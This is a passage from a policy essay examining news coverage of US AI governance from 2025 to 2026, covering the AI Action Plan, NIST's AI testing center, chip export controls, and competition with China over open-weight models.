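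Industry groups largely praised the plan, according to FedScoop, and Axios thought most of it let technology companies proceed freely. *The Trump AI Action Plan Is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, argued that companies would come to regret the plan because they need predictable rules and a later president could reverse policy again. The worry was reasonable, since Biden's order had lasted less than fifteen months, but it applies to any policy that rests on executive action and would have applied equally if Trump had kept Biden's rules.

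The best evidence that the plan was more than deregulation comes from an opponent, Public Knowledge. Its *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* accuses the administration of giving companies free rein and removing protections against discrimination, but credits the plan with continuing important work on evaluation, interpretability, control and security risks. Axios wrote that the plan concentrated on speeding up AI rather than on concerns such as model safety. That is an accurate description of the plan's balance, but a reader could easily have concluded from it that the plan didn't address safety at all.

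### The unpublished NIST report

Knight wrote about NIST again in August 2025, in *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*. In October 2024, AI researchers had taken part in a red-teaming exercise, organized with NIST, at a security conference in Virginia. Knight reported that they found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave and exposed weaknesses in NIST's guidance for testing them. The researchers wrote a report, but NIST did not publish it.

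According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told Knight that NIST had held the findings back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said releasing such work had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on tobacco and climate change. NIST and the Commerce Department did not comment.

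In *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, one of the report's authors wrote that it "was never published", noted that the date was January 2025, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. This supports Knight on the timing and on the fact that the report was not published, but the only evidence for the motive comes from his unnamed sources. If they are right, officials suppressed the report because they anticipated what Trump's appointees would want, without needing an order from the new administration.

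Knight saw an irony in the Action Plan, which calls for the same kind of exercise. The plan directs several agencies to organize a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for security vulnerabilities and other weaknesses. It also directs NIST to revise its risk framework. The unpublished report would have helped with both, since it recorded how such an event had gone and where NIST's guidance had fallen short. The report might also have been awkward, because participants had looked for misinformation, among other problems, and the plan calls for removing that word from the framework.

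### The institute in 2026

CAISI took up much of the work the plan gave it. NIST announced an agreement for the center to support AI evaluation in federal procurement, and another for joint research with the nonprofit OpenMined. It also announced a consortium on AI "innovation and adoption", with six groups working on measurement and evaluation. In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

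The White House then gave the most sensitive testing to agencies other than CAISI. In his order of June 2, 2026, which set up the voluntary review of frontier models, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI.

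After reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its test results, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish "to the extent possible". In the same letter, his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he supported a role for the NSA. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's public tests of DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. There is a case for keeping details of a model's hacking abilities secret, since they could help an attacker. The case is weaker for general results, which customers need when they choose a model.

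In October 2026, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Most of the center's duties still concern voluntary standards and agreements. Its national security testing is limited to unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

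The change in supervision mattered more than the change of name. In March 2025, Knight could not establish whether anyone at the White House was shaping the institute's agenda. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months earlier. By November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described an office that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

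The center has still published some work despite the halt. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Wall Street Journal's report, is on NIST's website. It has also issued guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing, and is taking public comments until February 22, 2027, on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives its user. None of these documents includes the government's findings on the newest American models.

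## Competition with China in Knight's policy reporting

Competition with China affected American chip sales more directly than it affected model testing. A week before Biden left office, his officials announced an export rule for advanced chips and models.

### The AI Diffusion rule

WIRED covered the announcement the same day in *New US Rule Aims to Block China's Access to AI Chips* (January 2025). The repost on the blog Awesome Capital has no byline, so it is safer to credit WIRED than Knight.

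Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but WIRED reported that they had built cutting-edge AI on computer clusters in other countries. The Commerce Department tried to stop this by controlling sales to most of the world. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* describes three tiers of countries, and WIRED gave most of the terms:

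| Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most powerful closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the UK and Taiwan | Few restrictions | Few restrictions |
| Most other countries | Up to 1,700 without special permission, a license for more | License required |
| Countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea | Already barred | Barred for the first time |

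WIRED's story left out the national caps on chips. According to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025), orders below about 1,700 chips did not count against a country's cap, so universities and hospitals could keep buying. The caps mattered more to governments and companies planning large data centers.

The control on model weights was new. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo justified it by saying that adversaries could use chips and weights to run nuclear simulations or develop biological weapons. The control applied to closed models that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as Biden's reporting requirement, so it would not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. It exempted open-weight models, and the White House promised in a fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength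 in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the rule would not "in any way inhibit" their publication.

An unnamed senior official told WIRED that China was six to 18 months behind the United States and said, "We believe we're in a critical window right now." The official was defending a last-minute rule and had a reason to stress urgency. The range was also wide, and at the low end, the rule's 120-day consultation period would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead.

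Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. The company stood to lose sales, but Brookings also expected the rule to damage American leadership. Their concern was reasonable for the middle tier, since a country that cannot get enough American chips has good reason to look for another supplier.

WIRED expected Trump's officials to hear comments on the AI diffusion rule, perhaps modify it, and then enforce it. Instead, BIS began to rescind the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The bureau told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, treated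 the Action Plan as part of the effort to replace the rule, although the plan could only recommend new controls.

### DeepSeek and the narrowing lead

A week after the announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. Knight covered DeepSeek in 2025. The company's success started an argument over whether export controls worked.

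Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers with few chips were learning to use them more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion, noting that DeepSeek had trained V3, the base model for R1, on Nvidia chips because Huawei's were worse and scarcer. Huawei's 2022 chip was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, while industry leaders were tripling performance between generations. RAND thought the United States would have to enforce the controls vigilantly to keep its lead, and noted that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made at least hundreds of thousands of controlled chip dies for Huawei.

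These accounts are partly compatible. Engineers who are short of chips can learn to use them more efficiently and still end up with a worse model than they could have built with more. DeepSeek's dependence on Nvidia supports RAND's view that the controls had something to restrict, but not the hope that they could keep China far behind.

In April 2025, WIRED reported on Stanford's annual AI Index in *The AI Race Has Gotten Crowded—and China Is Closing In on the US*, a story that Knight posted himself. It said that only OpenAI and Google had truly cutting-edge AI in the year ChatGPT went viral, and that the race had since become more global and competitive. That competition weakened the Diffusion rule's premise that the United States could decide who got advanced AI by controlling its own companies.

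China also published a global AI governance plan on July 26, 2025, three days after Trump's Action Plan, and proposed a new international organization. Chinese authorities launched the World AI Cooperation Organization a year later, at the first World AI Conference that Xi Jinping attended, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). Jamestown saw the organization as a way to promote non-Western aims, especially in developing countries. Washington had left room for this because its plan stopped short of calling for global collaboration on AI safety, as Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) noted.

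### The reversal on chip sales

Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) reported that Biden's officials had called export controls a "new strategic asset" for keeping as large a lead as possible. Nvidia responded by designing the H20, a chip for China that stayed just within the limits and is better suited to running models than to training them.

Trump blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met him at the White House on July 10, and four days later the company announced that it would again apply for licenses after receiving assurances, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. AMD, a rival chipmaker, received similar assurances. In August, the two companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

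Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software have less reason to switch to Huawei's, and Huawei then earns less to spend on better chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation". Rhodium doubted Lutnick's theory because Beijing was determined to end its dependence on American technology and so might not let developers become reliant on it.

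The Action Plan appeared a week after the reversal and described denying advanced computing to adversaries as "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Just Security noted that this conflicted with the reversal and found little guidance in the plan on weighing Nvidia's market share against the benefits of denying access. A senior official acknowledged that the plan did not address the security concerns about the H20, according to w.media's *Trump expands AI exports, fast-tracks data center buildout under new blueprint*.

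The plan was firmer on enforcement. It recommended tracking the location of advanced chips and extending controls to components of chipmaking machines. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* highlighted both proposals. Smuggling gave the government good reason to strengthen enforcement. Chatham House cited a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced processors had reached China in the three months after Trump tightened controls. But the administration was also licensing sales, so it had to explain which chips were dangerous, and Trump kept changing his position. In December 2025, he agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue.

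WIRED returned to the subject on January 29, 2026, in *Nvidia’s Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off*. The article covered Huang's lobbying and how renewed sales might change both countries' chip strategies, according to a summary by CSET, whose researcher Sam Bresnick contributed to the story.

### Knight's newsletter on open models

Knight addressed the competition most directly in *The US Needs an Open Source AI Intervention to Beat China*, a newsletter WIRED published in November 2025. He wrote about open-weight models, where Chinese companies were overtaking American ones.

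Knight's main source was Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and founder of the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models). Lambert argues that researchers need open models they can take apart and study, and that companies use open models because they can adapt them and run them themselves. If the best open models are Chinese, he argues, much of the world's research and many of its products will depend on Chinese technology, even while American companies sell the most capable closed models.

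Lambert estimated that the United States could build and maintain a leading open model for about $100 million a year, which is very little by the industry's standards. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion that year. At that rate, they would spend $100 million about every 80 minutes. Lambert's estimate predates the much larger Chinese models of 2026, which could cost considerably more to match.

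Lambert first called his idea for ATOM the American DeepSeek Project. In *Towards American Truly Open Models*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he described ATOM as a community movement, not an attempt to raise money or start an organization. Knight dated its launch to July 4, but the report that Slashdot excerpted dated it to a Monday in early August. The name change probably explains the difference.

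More than a dozen industry figures signed up, including Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, Jason Kwon of OpenAI and Oleksii Kuchaiev of Nvidia. Lambert said of America's lack of progress, "A lot of it is a coordination problem." Meta's Llama 4 had met a disappointing reception that April, and no other American company followed with a major open model until OpenAI released two the day after ATOM's August launch. The shortage had therefore eased somewhat by the time Knight wrote.

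Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, called for more openness than publishing weights alone. According to Scientific American, an open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study and modify it, while an open-weight release can leave the training data and development history hidden. More openness would help researchers find out why a model behaves as it does. Companies have reasons to resist, since revealing training data can expose them to copyright claims and their methods are valuable to competitors.

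Andrew Trask, who founded OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to learn from private data without taking possession of it, offered a proposal about data. Better access to such data could help American developers without requiring them to buy more chips, but it would help closed models as much as open ones unless the government attached conditions.

The headline's advice therefore relies on three people who already work on open models or data sharing. Lambert's employer builds open models and would be an obvious candidate for any public money. The advice may still be right, but Knight's sources had professional reasons to want what the headline presents as a national need.

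Four months earlier, the Action Plan had supported much of their case. It called for leading American open models "founded on American values" and noted that such models could become global standards in business and research. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models. To help them, it recommended making computing power easier for start-ups and academics to buy, expanding a national program that gives researchers computing and data, and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. It also proposed secure facilities where researchers could use restricted federal data, which overlaps with Trask's interest.

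The plan did not propose a publicly funded national model. The closest thing came in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years for open models. That is about $30 million a year, less than a third of Lambert's figure.

### The gap in 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day, it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for front-end coding (programming what users see on a website), according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). That is a narrow test, but The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* judged K3 only slightly less capable than the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

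Estimates of the gap depend on what people measure. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the two countries close to parity in model performance, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reported a clear American lead across many benchmarks and put China several months or more behind. DW (2026) wrote that China had gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind, but the larger figure is hard to reconcile with the Biden official's estimate of six to 18 months. Compared with that estimate, the gap had shrunk to around the low end of the range.

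The United States kept a much larger advantage in computing. Caixin's summary of the Index counts 5,427 American AI data centers, more than ten times as many as any other country, and puts US private investment in AI at 23 times China's. It also warns that the supply of advanced chips depends entirely on factories in Taiwan. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan told the committee that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only computing power mattered.

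The shortage affected China's best companies. Scientific American reported in July that Moonshot had run short of computing capacity and that chip controls were constraining Chinese developers. This supports RAND's view that the controls have a real effect. But other companies can run an open-weight model on their own chips, so a shortage at Moonshot limits Moonshot's own service more than the spread of its technology.

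Price had also become important. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already moving from premium American models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 appeared. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warned that America's frontier-model strategy might be losing ground to these cheaper models, much as Lambert had feared.

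*Two Loops* (2026), published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, argues that chip controls mainly restrict the training of frontier models. They are poorly suited to slowing what China gains by deploying AI in its factories, which produces data for further improvements. Because Washington loosened the controls in 2025, the narrowing gap between U.S. and Chinese AI doesn't by itself show how well the original policy would have worked.

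### Does the race justify lighter rules?

The Action Plan, as quoted by Asia Times, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. At the launch, Vice President JD Vance said that if Americans were "regulating ourselves to death" and China caught up, they should blame their own leaders. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, a July 2025 letter to readers of the education company DeepLearning.AI, urged democracies to remove roadblocks to building models that support human rights and the rule of law.

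This argument is plausible where a rule delays a product. The Economist reported that Washington blocked Fable for three weeks in 2026 and that the interruption pushed companies toward open models. A company that has downloaded an open model can't lose access to it overnight, as a customer of a closed model can. But the argument can't justify repealing every rule, since the reporting requirement would have taken companies little time and would not have delayed a release.

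China's record also counts against Vance's version. Beijing regulates generative AI, and Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that one of its main regulations calls for "equal emphasis on development and security". Chinese companies narrowed the gap under those rules. America's weakness in open models had other causes, including Meta's disappointing release and the lack of coordination that Lambert described.

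Talk of a race doesn't always lead to lighter rules. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) reported that after K3, the White House and Congress considered proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, which Silicon Valley overwhelmingly opposed. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* discusses how American companies also wanted the government to act against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Competition with China doesn't by itself determine which policy to choose, since people in Washington have used it to argue for both restricting and selling chips, and for both promoting and limiting open models.

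Some critics think the framing serves the industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it partly to the National Security Commission on AI, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired and which included many industry insiders. In 2021, the commission warned about China's progress and called for more research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter export controls. The article mistakenly dates controls on model weights to October 2022, more than two years before the Diffusion rule introduced them. Its account of who stood to gain is still useful, but people who gain from warning about a threat can be right about it, and the models of 2026 show that Chinese competition was real.

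The framing can also discourage cooperation on safety, because each government may think its own restraint would help the other. Knight raised a similar concern about military AI in 2023. In Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China to open vs. closed* (2026), Shao and Graylin proposed that both countries keep their national security programs but treat civilian AI as a global public good. They hoped this would weaken an arms race narrative that they blamed for a trillion dollars of spending that year.

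Any such arrangement would have to account for what open models can now do. In September 2026, Anthropic published a test of GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, on 100 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. Willison (2026) quotes the finding that GLM-5.3 fully hijacked a program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public that spring. The previous version, GLM-5.2, had never succeeded.

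Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model once it is online, and neither Biden's reporting requirement nor Trump's voluntary review would stop a Chinese company from publishing one. In an August 2025 analysis quoted by WorldECR (2025), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics wrote that if Chinese companies kept releasing strong open models, advanced capabilities would spread "no matter what the US does". That weakens the case for strict American rules as a way to contain dangerous abilities, and also the case for lighter rules, since outpacing China would not stop the spread either.

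Much therefore depends on Beijing. Xi endorsed open source at the Shanghai conference the day after K3's release, and Lambert concluded in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Xi had "very directly committed" China's AI to openness. Webster disagreed because Xi had called for security and control in the same speech, and thought China had not yet decided how to balance these with openness. The full speech supports Webster, since CNAS quotes Xi asking for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI safety that fall, which gave American officials a chance to explore that concern directly.
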